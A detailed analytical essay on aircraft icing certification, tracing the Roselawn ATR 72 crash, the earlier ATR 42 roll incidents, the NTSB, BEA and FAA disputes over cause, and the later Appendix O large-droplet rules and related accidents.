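The median can mislead a designer even when there is no drizzle. Jeck points out that designers treat 40 microns as the diameter of an actual drop when they calculate how far back ice protection should reach, whereas the envelope's 40 microns is a median. In a cloud at the edge of the continuous envelope, half the water is therefore in drops larger than 40 microns, which can land further back. Such clouds are rare, and the envelope specifies little water for them, which presumably explains why the convention has caused so little trouble in ordinary clouds.

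### The 99% aim

According to Lewis, the aim was full protection in "roughly 99 percent" of icing encounters. The envelope's designers accepted slight, temporary losses of performance and expected crews to take evasive action occasionally. They did not say how a crew would know when to do so.

To turn the aim into curves, they looked for combinations of water content, drop size and temperature in which all three values would be exceeded at once only one time in a thousand. They judged this roughly equivalent to having 99% of encounters inside the envelope. The two figures differ because a cloud can be outside the envelope without being extreme in all three variables.

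Lewis told the FAA symposium that extrapolating to one in a thousand from so few encounters was "more than daring, it was downright foolhardy". The sample sizes support his judgment. If the encounters were independent, there was a 48% chance that the 73 in cumulus included none from the worst 1%, and a 19% chance for the 167 in layered cloud. The gaps were filled using cloud physics and experience with heated wings that already worked.

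By 1969 Canadian researchers had measured water content in 1,182 icing encounters, and the Soviet weather service had made 4,800 measurements. The average of their 99th percentiles agreed very well with the American research figure of about 0.8 grams per cubic metre. This is good evidence that the result holds for water content, but Lewis had seen only a few new measurements of drop size in twenty years. The 99% also covers only the encounters that researchers sampled, and they had hardly sampled freezing drizzle or freezing rain.

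The 63% chance, given earlier, of leaving the envelope at least once in a hundred encounters takes the 99% at face value. For n encounters the chance is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is about 10% for 10 encounters, 50% for 69 and 95% for 300. Weather flights over the oceans met icing about once every 3,000 miles. At that rate, an aircraft flying 1,000 miles a day would reach its hundredth encounter in about ten months.

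The real chance of meeting icing outside the envelope depends on where an aircraft flies, because encounters are not independent. Cold air crossing Lake Erie in autumn and early winter produces unusually thick cloud over northern Ohio, and an airline based nearby meets it repeatedly. Suppose one aircraft in ten flies in a region where 5% of icing encounters fall outside the envelope, while for the rest the figure is 0.56%. The fleet average is still 1%. After 100 encounters, the chance of having been outside the envelope at least once is 99% for an aircraft in that region and 43% for any other. Encounters are even less independent in a holding pattern, where an aircraft flies back into the same cloud every few minutes.

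Lewis recommended in 1969 that regulators base future changes mainly on operating experience, which by then far exceeded the data from any measurement programme. This is sensible for conditions that aircraft meet often and survive, but the evidence for changes covering rare and dangerous conditions may have to come from accidents.

### How manufacturers show compliance

Section 25.1419 requires a manufacturer to show that its aircraft can operate safely throughout the two main envelopes. No one can fly every combination of conditions, so engineers first use analysis to find the worst ones, which are not always at the corners of the envelopes. Larger drops land further back but come with less water. Warmer air lets water run back along the wing before it freezes, but with too much heat it doesn't freeze. The thickest ice isn't always the most harmful either. In a brochure that the NTSB reprinted,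 ATR told operators that the first few millimetres cause most of the loss of maximum lift.

Since 2007 the rules have required the manufacturer to find the most critical ice for each phase of flight: takeoff, final takeoff, en route, holding, approach and landing. Under the FAA's *Appendix C to Part 25* (2016), the manufacturer can use the ice from one phase for another if it shows that the substituted ice is worse. For takeoff, it must assume that the crew does not switch on the ice protection below 400 feet.

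The conventional test for holding lasts 45 minutes, typically with 22-micron drops and 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre. FAA guidance already recommended it when ATR was designing its aircraft. Engineers don't reduce the water content to account for the distance flown, because the whole holding pattern might lie inside the worst 17.4 nautical miles of cloud. The NTSB described these values as the centre of the envelope and not the worst case. That description is fair for drop size but seems harsh for water content, since an aircraft at 175 knots covers 131 nautical miles in 45 minutes, and the continuous envelope would require less than half as much water over that distance.

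An icing tunnel offers the most control. NASA's tunnel in Cleveland, as its staff described it to the FAA symposium, sprayed water from 77 nozzles into refrigerated air. Its test section was 9 feet wide, but the cloud was uniform over only about 3 by 5 feet, so engineers could test an engine inlet or a piece of wing but not a whole aircraft. At that time, the tunnel produced median drop diameters of about 10 to 20 microns, which left out much of the envelope. The largest drops, however, were two to four times the median.

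To test the whole aircraft, engineers make artificial ice in the predicted shapes, attach it to the airframe and fly in dry air. The ice stays the same from one flight to the next, and a pilot can deliberately stall the aircraft in clear weather. However, the test depends on accurate predictions. If the analysis predicts no ice behind the deicing boots, engineers won't test the aircraft with ice there.

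A spray tanker produces real ice by releasing water ahead of the test aircraft, which flies in the plume. The Air Force tanker that ATR used at Edwards Air Force Base after the accident could vary the drops from 24 to 140 microns, but its plume was so narrow that the resulting ridge of ice covered only about 40% of the span in front of the ailerons. A Learjet measured the cloud before each run. When engineers processed the same raw readings by two generally accepted methods, the drop sizes and water contents differed by as much as a factor of two. A test recorded at 40 microns might therefore have taken place at 20, and the NTSB warned that some certified aircraft may never have flown in the conditions their documents describe.

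Flights in natural icing are a check on all the other methods. The crew looks for suitable cloud, measures it, and compares the ice with the predictions. But the crew can collect data only in the conditions it finds, and clouds near the edge of the envelope are rare because the envelope was drawn that way.

### The ATR 72's original tests

The FAA approved the first ATR 72 in November 1989 and, in December 1992, the version that later crashed at Roselawn. The ATR 72's icing tests were in some respects stricter than normal. Section 25.1419 did not then explicitly require manufacturers to determine how ice affected handling and performance, so the French authority, the DGAC, had written a special condition that did. The ATR 72 was the first aircraft it applied to. ATR had to examine stalls, stall warnings, takeoff speeds and control with ice on the aircraft. The tests included pushing the nose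 down until everything aboard was weightless, to check the tail. Some manufacturers thought these demands excessive.

According to the NTSB, ATR used software from ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, to calculate where ice would form. It then flew the aircraft with artificial ice shapes, and afterwards in natural icing. The aircraft passed the 45-minute holding test. However, the number of test points in natural icing was "limited to available icing conditions", and none was near 0 °C, the part of the envelope where water is most likely to run back before freezing and ice is most likely to slide or break off unevenly.

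After the accident, a joint FAA and DGAC review identified two other gaps in the programme. ATR had not tested the aircraft with different ice on the left and right wings, though such tests were not standard practice. The special condition also did not require manufacturers to test handling with the flaps in a different position from the one in which the ice had built up.

The NTSB's own evidence casts doubt on its argument that the FAA, by accepting a few test points well inside the envelope, had "effectively precluded any chance" of discovering the fault that brought down Flight 4184. When ATR flew behind the tanker in conditions representative of Appendix C, ice formed only on the area covered by the boots, which removed it, and the ailerons behaved normally until the stall-protection system activated. Those runs can't have covered every combination of conditions near 0 °C, so more test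 points in natural icing might still have revealed something. But when the tanker sprayed larger drops, a ridge of ice formed behind the boots, as investigators concluded had happened on Flight 4184, and no rule had required ATR to test drops of that size.

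## The earlier incidents and the dispute over who should have acted

Airline crews had already flown ATRs through larger drops, usually without knowing it. After the Roselawn accident, the NTSB searched the service records of the ATR 72 and the smaller ATR 42, which has almost the same design. It found 24 incidents since 1986 in which crews had trouble with roll control, all on the ATR 42. Thirteen happened in icing. In five of those, the weather was consistent with freezing drizzle or freezing rain, and the ailerons moved without a command from the pilots or the autopilot.

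On Flight 4184, a ridge of ice behind the de-icing boots disturbed the airflow so that the air pulled an aileron up instead of pushing it back towards neutral. This hinge-moment reversal rolled the aircraft 77 degrees to the right. It began at an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) of only about 5 degrees, well below the angles at which an ATR's stall-protection system acts. With the flaps up in icing, that system shakes the control column at 11.2 degrees and pushes the nose down at 15.3.

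### Five ATR 42 incidents

These are approximate figures for the moment the autopilot disconnected and for the steepest bank that followed. They come from the NTSB and from the petition against its findings that ATR's chief executive submitted (Bouvier, 1999).

| Place and date | Speed (knots) | Angle of attack | Steepest bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosinee, Wisconsin, December 1988 | 154 | 11.5° | 80° |
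| Indian Ocean, April 1991 | 160 | 11° | 40° |
| Brecon, Wales, August 1991 | 145 | 11.5° | 50° |
| Newark, New Jersey, March 1993 | 170 | 7° | 52° |
| Burlington, Massachusetts, January 1994 | 144 | 11.5° | 54° |
| Roselawn, October 1994 (first roll) | 185 | 5° | 77° |

The Mosinee crew worked for Simmons Airlines, which later operated Flight 4184 under the American Eagle name. They were turning at 3,200 feet in freezing rain, with the de-icing boots off, when the aircraft rolled. They lost 600 feet before recovering. In a confidential safety report, they said they could not see the clear ice on the airframe and asked for an indicator to reveal it.

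The next two incidents involved Air Mauritius and Ryanair crews cruising at 16,000 and 18,000 feet. Both crews had left the propellers at 77% of maximum speed, although ATR required 86% in icing to limit the build-up of ice on the blades. The Air Mauritius crew had not switched on the boots, and the Ryanair crew switched them on only two and a half minutes before the upset.

At Newark, a Continental Express ATR 42 rolled four times during its approach. The pilots reported that the controls felt "spongy" before the last roll. The captain saw about three inches of ice behind the de-icing boots along the whole wing.

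According to ATR's March 1994 analysis, the Burlington crew, also from Continental Express, had the boots on and the propellers at 86%. In the 1999 petition, however, Bouvier blamed the crew for flying too slowly and for not increasing propeller speed as the procedures required. The charge about propeller speed is hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis, unless ATR meant that the crew should have gone above 86%.

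### What ATR and the authorities did

ATR's analysis of Mosinee was fairly close to the explanation investigators later gave for Roselawn. The company concluded that the hinge moments, the turning forces that the air exerts on the ailerons, had changed, probably because ice had formed behind the boots. In March 1989 the French authority, the DGAC, told the FAA that uneven ice in front of the ailerons had most probably caused the incident.

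ATR gave operators a milder account in January 1989, telling them that freezing rain had affected the aileron forces until the autopilot could no longer hold the bank angle. It said that neither the aircraft nor its procedures needed to change, and advised crews to avoid freezing rain "where practical". It did not warn them that the ailerons could swing almost to their stops on their own. ATR's new simulator package also omitted this behavior, and the simulated aircraft rolled only after the stall warning.

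ATR later added an ice-warning system and, in 1990, vortex generators, which are small vanes on top of the wing that help the air stay attached ahead of the ailerons. The vanes raised the angle of attack at which a reversal would occur. The FAA apparently expected more from them, since it described design changes that would "remove the source of the problem" when it proposed making them compulsory. The agency required them in September 1992 through an airworthiness directive, a binding order covering aircraft already in service, and lifted an earlier ban on using the ATR 42's autopilot in icing.

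ATR also proposed additions to the ATR 42's manuals. German and Canadian authorities adopted some of them, but the DGAC and the FAA did not. According to the NTSB, the DGAC declined because the additions dealt with a condition outside the certification envelope. The NTSB doubted that the additions would have helped much, since they did not describe sudden aileron movements either.

After the two incidents in 1991, ATR sent operators a brochure called *All Weather Operations*. It said that freezing rain could cause ice to form well beyond the usual areas and that crews should hold the controls firmly if they had to disconnect the autopilot. It also said that aileron forces would increase somewhat but otherwise remain conventional. Simmons did not give the brochure to its pilots because it thought some of the contents conflicted with federal rules and its manuals already covered most of the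 rest.

ATR attributed the Newark incident to turbulence and freezing rain. In the Burlington incident, it found that drag had increased in a way "incompatible with the most severe assumptions" in the certification rules. ATR made this finding seven months before Roselawn, but neither it nor the DGAC then ran new tests in large droplets.

### Who received the analyses

ATR gave its analyses of all five incidents to the DGAC and to the BEA, the French accident investigators. ATR said it had also given the FAA its Mosinee analysis but could not confirm that the FAA had received the other four. Two FAA staff members testified that the agency had not received any of the five.

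The NTSB originally found that the DGAC had failed to share information that its airworthiness agreement with the United States and the international aviation convention required it to share. The NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002) withdrew the claim that the agreements required this. They required the DGAC to pass on mandatory changes and inspections, but not a manufacturer's analysis of an incident that had led to no such action. So when the DGAC decided that an incident needed no mandatory action, it had no duty to send the FAA the evidence that might have led the FAA to disagree. The NTSB asked the FAA to obtain such analyses in future. The FAA replied that it lacked the resources to review the thousands of reports this would involve.

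Some of the evidence was already in the United States. Simmons's parent company had much of the relevant information, but the FAA had little. Continental Express told ATR about the Burlington incident but did not tell the NTSB, which it was not required to notify. In a 1989 paper, an FAA manager wrote that ten ATR icing incidents deserved further study and asked for flight tests with irregular ice shapes. When the NTSB asked for a reply to that paper, the FAA could not find one.

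The NTSB investigated the Mosinee incident and in 1990 attributed it to a stall caused by clear ice, without mentioning the ailerons. It said it had not seen ATR's analysis until after Roselawn, but Bouvier maintained that French investigators had presented its full contents at NTSB headquarters in March 1989.

### Was the accident foreseeable?

The NTSB held that the earlier incidents should have prompted ATR and the authorities to act. The FAA disagreed. In its comments on the DGAC's petition, it accepted that the incidents formed a pattern, but argued that all five differed from Roselawn, where the aileron moved first, because a stall had started the roll and the ailerons had moved afterwards.

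Flight recorder data largely support the FAA's account of the order of events. At Mosinee the aircraft was already rolling when the ailerons swung over, and in 2002 the NTSB conceded that some degree of stall had come first in every case. Most of the earlier crews also had more warning than the crew of Flight 4184, which lost very little speed. The Burlington aircraft slowed from 200 to 145 knots at about 6 knots a minute, so its crew had roughly nine minutes to notice.

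The ailerons mattered even if the stall came first. The NTSB found that they had moved in the direction of the roll, sometimes faster than any pilot or aircraft system could have moved them, and had made the upsets worse. ATR replied that unpowered ailerons normally behave this way after a stall, and a joint FAA and DGAC review had judged the behaviour acceptable in the certification tests. But ATR had set its stall-protection thresholds partly to keep crews from encountering this behaviour. In the incidents, it occurred before the aircraft reached an angle of attack of 15.3 degrees, at which the system pushes the nose down. That comparison makes the NTSB's case look slightly stronger than it is, because the column starts shaking at 11.2 degrees, and four of the five upsets began at about that angle.

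The Newark upset began at 7 degrees, and the FAA treated it as an exception caused partly by gusts. ATR had reproduced the aircraft's motion in a simulation using only turbulence and wind gusts. The NTSB answered that the recorded load had varied by only about 0.2 g, and that the ailerons had repeatedly deflected at about the same angle of attack, which gusts alone would not explain. The crew's report of ice behind the boots also supports the NTSB's view. But Bouvier pointed out that the NTSB had itself described severe turbulence in its factual report, and that it still hadn't published a probable cause six years after the incident.

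The FAA also argued, and repeats in its account of the accident, that the earlier incidents showed no evidence of higher-than-normal forces on the control wheel. But ATR itself wrote in its analysis of the Air Mauritius incident that "unusual control forces" had led to the roll, and it recommended training crews to handle them. Uneven ice making one wing heavy could have produced those forces without a hinge-moment reversal, so they don't prove that the mechanism was the same as in the accident. Even at Roselawn, ATR estimated the initial force at about 60 pounds, which was within the limit for a brief effort.

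The FAA and the DGAC also argued that the remedies for the earlier incidents would not have prevented Roselawn, so the problem there must have been different. But four of the five incidents happened after ATR introduced vortex generators, so the generators had evidently not solved the earlier problem either.

The exact sequence at Roselawn would have been very hard to predict. The crew held in drizzle with the flaps at 15 degrees, which lowered the wing's angle of attack and let ice form further back on its upper surface. They then retracted the flaps, which raised the angle again. ATR's chief test pilot testified that nobody had known about this effect. In 1990 ATR had flown with artificial ice behind the boots and found no serious effect on control. But that ice was on the underside of the wing and only a quarter of an inch high, and tests after the accident showed that it took at least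 half an inch of ice on the upper surface to cause a premature reversal.

The earlier incidents supported a less exact prediction. ATR 42s had repeatedly entered icing that their de-icing boots could not handle, and crews had lost control of roll, in one case with all the ice protection on. That was enough to justify the large-droplet tests that ATR carried out within two months of the crash. A week after the crash, the NTSB cited both the accident and the earlier incidents when it suggested that a little ice might disturb the air over the ailerons and abruptly change their hinge moments. In 2002 it settled on a similar view of the earlier evidence, saying that the available data might have prompted more research but that any stronger inference was too speculative.

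### Three accounts of the cause

In 1996 the NTSB gave the probable cause of the accident as a loss of control after a hinge-moment reversal, and attributed this directly to failures by ATR and the DGAC. In 2002 it revised the wording to give the physical events as the cause, and moved the organisations' failures to a list of contributing factors. It also added, as ATR had asked, that the drops and water content exceeded the icing envelope. The NTSB published the BEA's competing account as a second volume of its 1996 report.

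| | NTSB, 1996 | NTSB, 2002 | BEA, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR | Cause: did not fully disclose known effects of freezing precipitation | Contributed: inadequate response to earlier upsets | Contributed, with authorities and investigators: did not anticipate the reversal |
| DGAC | Cause: poor oversight, information not shared | Contributed, for the same reasons | Contributed, with other Western authorities: inadequate icing standards |
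| FAA | Contributed: icing rules and oversight | Contributed, for the same reasons | Contributed, as for the DGAC |
| Crew | Not blamed | "Unable to recover", but not blamed | Cause: long holding in drizzle with flaps at 15°. Contributed: poor vigilance and recovery |
| Air traffic control | Not blamed | Not blamed | Contributed: release, control and monitoring of the flight |

Besides demoting ATR's part in the accident, the NTSB now faulted the company for failing to investigate a recurring problem rather than for withholding known effects. It also deleted its findings that failures by ATR and the DGAC "led directly to this accident". According to AIN (2008), the NTSB conceded that it had wrongly implied that ATR and the DGAC knew the precise conditions would cause such an upset.

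The BEA argued that the crew knew they were in icing, never discussed how serious it was, and had ample opportunity to ask for another altitude. The crew did not report the icing to controllers, who did not ask about it. The captain left the cockpit for about five minutes, and the crew talked about unrelated matters. The BEA also considered a 15-degree flap setting unauthorised for holding, because the airline's manual described holding only with the flaps up.

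The BEA was right that the flaps mattered, and the FAA later restricted their use in icing, but the point is weaker as a criticism of the crew. The NTSB noted that no manual warned against holding with flaps extended in icing, and that ATR's brochure told pilots to extend them if they entered freezing rain. Both pilots had been back in their seats for several minutes when the aircraft rolled. Asking for another altitude might well have saved the flight, but the crew had no particular reason to ask, since they could not see the ridge and the boots appeared to be working.

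Both sides accepted that a reversal had occurred after ice grew behind the boots, in conditions outside the envelope, on an aircraft that met the certification rules. They also agreed that regulators and the industry had not sufficiently recognised the effects of freezing drizzle. The BEA generally supported the NTSB's safety recommendations but rejected much of the reasoning behind them.

### What crews thought icing approval meant

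The regulations gave pilots some reason to believe, mistakenly, that approval for icing covered all icing. Section 91.527 of the federal rules prohibits flight into known or forecast severe icing, but exempts aircraft whose ice protection meets the standards for transport aircraft. Severe icing was by definition icing that such equipment could not control and that crews had to leave immediately. Read literally, the exemption allowed an ATR to enter conditions its equipment could not handle.

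Flight 4184 operated under the airline rules, and section 121.629 of those rules barred a flight from continuing if the captain or dispatcher thought icing might endanger it. The rule relied on their judgment, and the airline's guidance was inconsistent. In 1991 Simmons managers sent pilots a memorandum setting out when they could fly ATRs in freezing drizzle and light freezing rain, but in December 1993 the company told them in a newsletter to stay out of icing where possible. The ATR 42's manual required crews to avoid freezing rain, but the ATR 72's did not, an omission that an ATR vice president called unintentional.

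The FAA had expressed much the same belief as the pilots. In 1981 the NTSB recommended setting limits on water content and drop size for individual aircraft. The FAA replied that it already evaluated icing-certified aircraft to "the full icing envelope expected in nature". It did not address the ambiguity in section 91.527 until 2007 and 2008, when it issued guidance that even aircraft approved for icing should not fly into severe icing.

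Even with clearer wording, a crew would not have known when they had crossed the limit. A pilot can read the maximum operating speed on an instrument, but the icing envelope is defined in microns and grams per cubic metre, and the NTSB found that crews had no reliable way to tell in flight whether the drops were too large. ATR's brochure listed heavy rain and shiny, transparent ice among the signs of freezing rain, but neither appeared in the tanker tests. The tests did produce ice on the side windows, which the Ryanair and Newark crews had also seen, but nobody had told ATR pilots what it meant.

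When crews cannot observe a limit, they are responsible for staying inside it but have no means of doing so. In this case, the unobservable limit also made the incidents easier to dismiss. The FAA and DGAC jointly reviewed the earlier events and concluded that they gave no evidence of a problem in any icing for which the ATR 72 was certified. This was a reasonable conclusion about compliance, but the same events were good evidence that crews could not tell when they had left the envelope.

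In August 1989, the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, had asked the FAA how pilots could tell whether they would meet freezing rain, and whether they should stay out of all icing if nobody could predict freezing rain. The FAA replied that freezing rain was rare, occurred at low altitude, and was generally easy to forecast and therefore avoidable. Three of the next four incidents happened at 16,000 feet or higher.

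## How the icing rules were rewritten after 1994

In December 1994, less than six weeks after the Roselawn crash, the FAA barred ATRs from flying in known or forecast icing. In January 1995 it replaced the ban with new operating restrictions, and then required operators to fit de-icing boots that reach further back over the outer wing, ahead of the ailerons. Changing the rules for new designs took another twenty years.

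### The fleet review and the directives

Other manufacturers also combined rubber boots with unpowered ailerons. The FAA says that in March 1995 it asked them and their national authorities to find out whether a ridge of ice behind the boots would cause control problems on similar aircraft in scheduled US service. Most manufacturers attached one-inch quarter-round shapes behind the boots, ahead of one aileron. They ran the aircraft along a runway at high speed, measured the force on the control wheel, and calculated what it would be at holding speed. Aerodynamic forces grow roughly with the square of speed, so 15 pounds at 90 knots becomes about 57 pounds at 175 knots, just under the 60-pound limit for a brief effort by the pilot.

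Every aircraft type passed. The calculation assumes that air flows over an iced wing in much the same way on a runway as in a holding pattern. That is a large assumption, because the fault depended on the angle of attack. Two types, the Embraer EMB-120 and the Saab 2000, flew behind the Air Force's icing tanker.

In 1996 the FAA issued airworthiness directives for aircraft with this combination of boots and controls, eventually covering 27 models, including the ATRs. The directives listed visual signs of severe icing and required crews to leave those conditions, but nobody had established how the aircraft would handle while leaving. The FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2010), the proposal for a new rule, still described the safety margins in large droplets as unknown.

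### Thirteen years behind schedule

In November 1997, the FAA assigned an advisory committee to define those conditions and the requirements for flying in them. The FAA's *Task 1* (1997), which includes the notice assigning the work, set a timetable of just over three years.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Committee sends the FAA a draft | January 2000 | November 2005 |
| FAA publishes a proposal | March 2000 | June 2010 |
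| FAA publishes the final rule | March 2001 | November 2014 |

The committee therefore took eight years and the FAA another nine.

In 2001, the FAA drafted a simpler rule. New aircraft with unpowered pitch or roll controls would have to alert crews to conditions in which ice could form behind the protected area, and crews would then have to leave those conditions. The committee's icing specialists, the Ice Protection Harmonization Working Group, had one meeting to review the draft. They split about evenly among accepting it, widening it but letting manufacturers show that leaving was unnecessary, and waiting.

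Those who wanted to wait pointed out that large-droplet icing had no engineering standard, no validated method of simulation, and no agreed test of whether an aircraft could fly safely in it. They also feared that manufacturers would fit expensive powered controls to aircraft that didn't need them, to escape the rule. But as the working group pointed out in its report, the lack of a standard was also an argument for the draft, because telling crews to leave such icing requires much less knowledge than approving them to stay in it.

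The parent group voted to wait, reasoning that a separate rule for airlines, which the committee had already proposed, would improve safety in the meantime. In 2011 the FAA adopted the part of that proposal about switching on ice protection. In 2014 it was still considering operating rules for large droplets. The 1996 directives already covered the most vulnerable aircraft types in service, which reduced the gap left by the delay.

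The Ice Protection Harmonization Working Group's *Task 2 Working Group Report on Supercooled Large Droplet Rulemaking* (2005) contains dissents from members about whether manufacturers must test in natural large droplets, which aircraft to exempt, whether to allow approval for only some of the new conditions, and which past accidents the new rule might have prevented. Embraer filed the dissent about accidents, and the regional airlines' association supported it.

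The FAA's final rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), took effect on January 5, 2015. The NTSB and others told the agency they were disappointed that the rule had taken so long.

### Describing a cloud by all its drops

The new icing envelope, Appendix O, keeps temperature, altitude and liquid water content as variables but replaces the single drop diameter with a curve. For each diameter, the curve gives the share of the cloud's water in drops of that size or smaller. Freezing drizzle and freezing rain each have two curves, one with a median diameter below 40 microns and one with a median above. Each curve is an average of distributions that research aircraft measured in flight.

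Appendix O in the eCFR classifies a cloud as freezing drizzle if its largest drops measure between 100 and 500 microns, and as freezing rain if they are larger. The envelope covers freezing drizzle up to 22,000 feet and freezing rain up to 12,000 feet.

To use a curve, an engineer splits it into size classes (the working group used ten), calculates how much water from each class hits the wing and where, and adds up the results. Suppose a wing catches 30% of the 20-micron drops in its path and 90% of the 200-micron drops. In a cloud containing only the smaller drops, it catches 30% of the water. If 30% of the water is in the larger drops instead, the median is still 20 microns, but the wing catches

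0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90% = 48%

More than half of that comes from the drizzle, which a designer using only the median would miss. Real drizzle drops also break up and splash, which makes the actual calculation much harder than this one.

The distance rule also differs. For an encounter H nautical miles long, the designer multiplies the water content by

S = 1.266 − 0.213 log₁₀ H

S is 1 at the standard 17.4 nautical miles and 0.84 at 100 nautical miles, where the Appendix C factor for layered cloud is 0.46. The requirement therefore eases much less for a long flight through large droplets than for one through ordinary cloud. When a manufacturer asked for the scientific basis of the 17.4-mile standard, the FAA replied that the choice was practical, because designers already knew the figure from Appendix C.

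The measurements were hard to get. *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, a paper by Boeing engineers Hood and Douglas, reports 48,301 half-minute samples from the research flights, or about 400 hours. Only 2,444 were usable, largely because many of the clouds also contained ice crystals, and only 640 went into the curves with a median above 40 microns. The FAA left University of Wyoming data out of the water-content limits because the university's aircraft lacked the probes needed to tell drops from ice particles.

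Some members of the public told the FAA that this was too little evidence to give the new envelope the same statistical standing as the old one. The agency answered that its full set of large-droplet data was statistically similar to the data behind Appendix C. That is a fairly modest defence, because Lewis had called his own extrapolation from the Appendix C data foolhardy. However, the new data cover the right kind of weather and come from better instruments.

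The rules still have two gaps. Appendix O covers only layered cloud and the air beneath it, and the working group disagreed about whether flight manuals needed a statement on large droplets in cumulus. There is also no sharp line between the Appendix C and Appendix O envelopes. Hood and Douglas show that a standard Appendix C cloud with a 25-micron median fits within the scatter of the drizzle measurements for about the first 80% of its water. The two kinds of cloud differ mainly in the last 20%, and a crew or an instrument may have to detect that difference in flight.

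### Three ways to comply

The FAA's *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022) reproduces section 25.1420, which lets a manufacturer choose how its aircraft will handle the large-droplet icing conditions defined in Appendix O. The aircraft can detect these conditions and leave, operate in a stated portion of them and leave when conditions exceed that portion, or operate in all of them.

An imaginary 50-seat turboprop weighs 45,000 pounds and has rubber de-icing boots and cable-operated ailerons. The rule applies to it on two counts, because it weighs less than 60,000 pounds and because its controls are reversible, meaning that air pushing on a control surface can move the pilot's controls. It holds at 180 knots, or 3 nautical miles a minute, so it crosses a standard cloud in 5.8 minutes.

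If the manufacturer chooses to detect and leave, it needs a means of detection, which can be visual signs or an instrument. It also has to estimate how long detection takes. The FAA refused to set a standard time, because it depends on the aircraft and its procedures. Suppose the estimate is three minutes. The manufacturer must then show that the aircraft flies safely with all the ice that builds up in this sequence:

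1. Ordinary icing before the large droplets begin.
2. Three minutes in large droplets before the crew notices.
3. Two more minutes while the crew reacts and talks to air traffic control.
4. One standard cloud of the worst large droplets on the way out (5.8 minutes).
5. One standard cloud of ordinary icing (5.8 minutes).

For a holding pattern, the total time in icing need not exceed 45 minutes, which leaves about 28 minutes for the ordinary icing at the start. The aircraft may not take off in large droplets, and if the crew encounters them in flight, it must leave all icing, including the ordinary kind.

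The manufacturer could instead seek approval for freezing drizzle but not freezing rain. The sequence is the same, except that the first 28 minutes may be in drizzle if that is worse than ordinary icing. The crew can take off and hold in drizzle, but needs a way to tell it from freezing rain, which is harder than noticing that ice has formed in an unusual place. In response to a complaint that pilots would have to make a scientific finding in flight, the FAA said the manufacturer must prove its detection method during certification.

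If an aircraft is approved for all Appendix O conditions, nobody has to detect them. To get this approval, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft can fly a holding pattern for 45 minutes in the worst large droplets, and that it can take off, approach and land in those conditions. The FAA said this might require test flights in natural large droplets until simulation improved.

These are the exposures in the holding case, to the nearest minute:

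| Choice | Approved icing | Unapproved large droplets | Ordinary icing on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and leave | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| Drizzle only | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| Throughout Appendix O | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Flight 4184 flew for about 24 minutes with its flaps extended, intermittently in drizzle, before it rolled. Under the detect-and-leave choice, the imaginary turboprop would have to be safe for only 11 minutes, less than half that time. The demonstration therefore shows little about safety if the crew doesn't notice the droplets in roughly the time the manufacturer estimated.

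For any of these choices, the manufacturer must analyse the ice protection and verify the analysis with at least one of the usual icing tests. The rule covers new designs, not aircraft already in service. The NTSB wanted the rule to cover every aircraft that had de-icing boots and was approved for flight in icing, but the FAA said it uses airworthiness directives to deal with unsafe conditions in existing aircraft.

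### Comair Flight 3272

A wider range of drop sizes would not have addressed every icing accident of the period. On January 9, 1997, Comair Flight 3272, an EMB-120, was approaching Detroit when it rolled, dived and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people aboard. The NTSB found that ice on the wings, low airspeed and retracted flaps together caused a loss of control after the autopilot disconnected.

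The EMB-120 had passed the fleet review less than two years earlier, but that review tested for a ridge of ice behind the boots. The NTSB thought Flight 3272 had probably collected a thin, rough layer that the crew might not have been able to see. Nobody measured the drops, so it is uncertain whether the cloud was within Appendix C's limits. The NTSB's explanation doesn't depend on this, because ordinary small drops can also leave thin, rough ice.

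A stall calculation shows how the three factors combine. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so if ice removes 35% of that lift, the stall speed rises by a factor of 1/√0.65, or about 24%. An aircraft that normally stalls at 115 knots with its flaps up would then stall at 143. Extending the flaps would lower both speeds. At 145 knots with the flaps up, the crew would have almost no margin instead of a comfortable one. This can happen in an ordinary cloud at an ordinary speed. An icing envelope that lists only properties of the weather can't describe such a limit, however wide a range of weather it covers.

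In 2005, Part 25 still had no specific requirements for performance or handling in icing (Federal Register, 2005). The FAA added them in 2007. In 2009 it required new designs to have ice detectors or manual procedures for activating ice protection in time, and it later issued a similar rule for airlines (Federal Register, 2011). Whether or not the FAA wrote these three rules with Flight 3272 in mind, they address that kind of accident more directly than Appendix O does.

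### Air France Flight 447 and ice crystals

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes for less than a minute. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft entered a stall from which the crew never recovered. The blockage therefore accounts only for how the accident began.

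An aircraft measures its airspeed by comparing two pressures. A pitot tube catches the oncoming air, and a second opening senses the still-air pressure outside. The difference grows with the square of speed, so if ice crystals partly block the tube and the difference falls to a quarter of its true value, the instrument shows half the true speed. Pitot tubes have heaters, but a dense cloud of crystals can take more heat to melt than the designers allowed for.

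Appendix C describes liquid drops at up to 30,000 feet and does not include ice crystals. Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet. Leaving out crystals was reasonable for wings, but heated probes and engines can collect them. The FAA knew of 14 cases between 1988 and 2009 in which crystals, alone or mixed with drops, had cut engine power, and 13 of these affected more than one engine.

The working group had been studying mixed ice and water since 1997, before the Flight 447 accident, but the accident affected how much the rule covered. In 2010 the FAA proposed a fairly narrow table of ice-crystal conditions for airspeed probes. Airbus, Boeing and two industry associations responded that the table left out known failures, citing the BEA's interim report on Flight 447. EASA made a similar objection. In the final rule, the FAA replaced the table with the much wider ice-crystal envelope it had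 drawn up for engines (Appendix D to Part 33).

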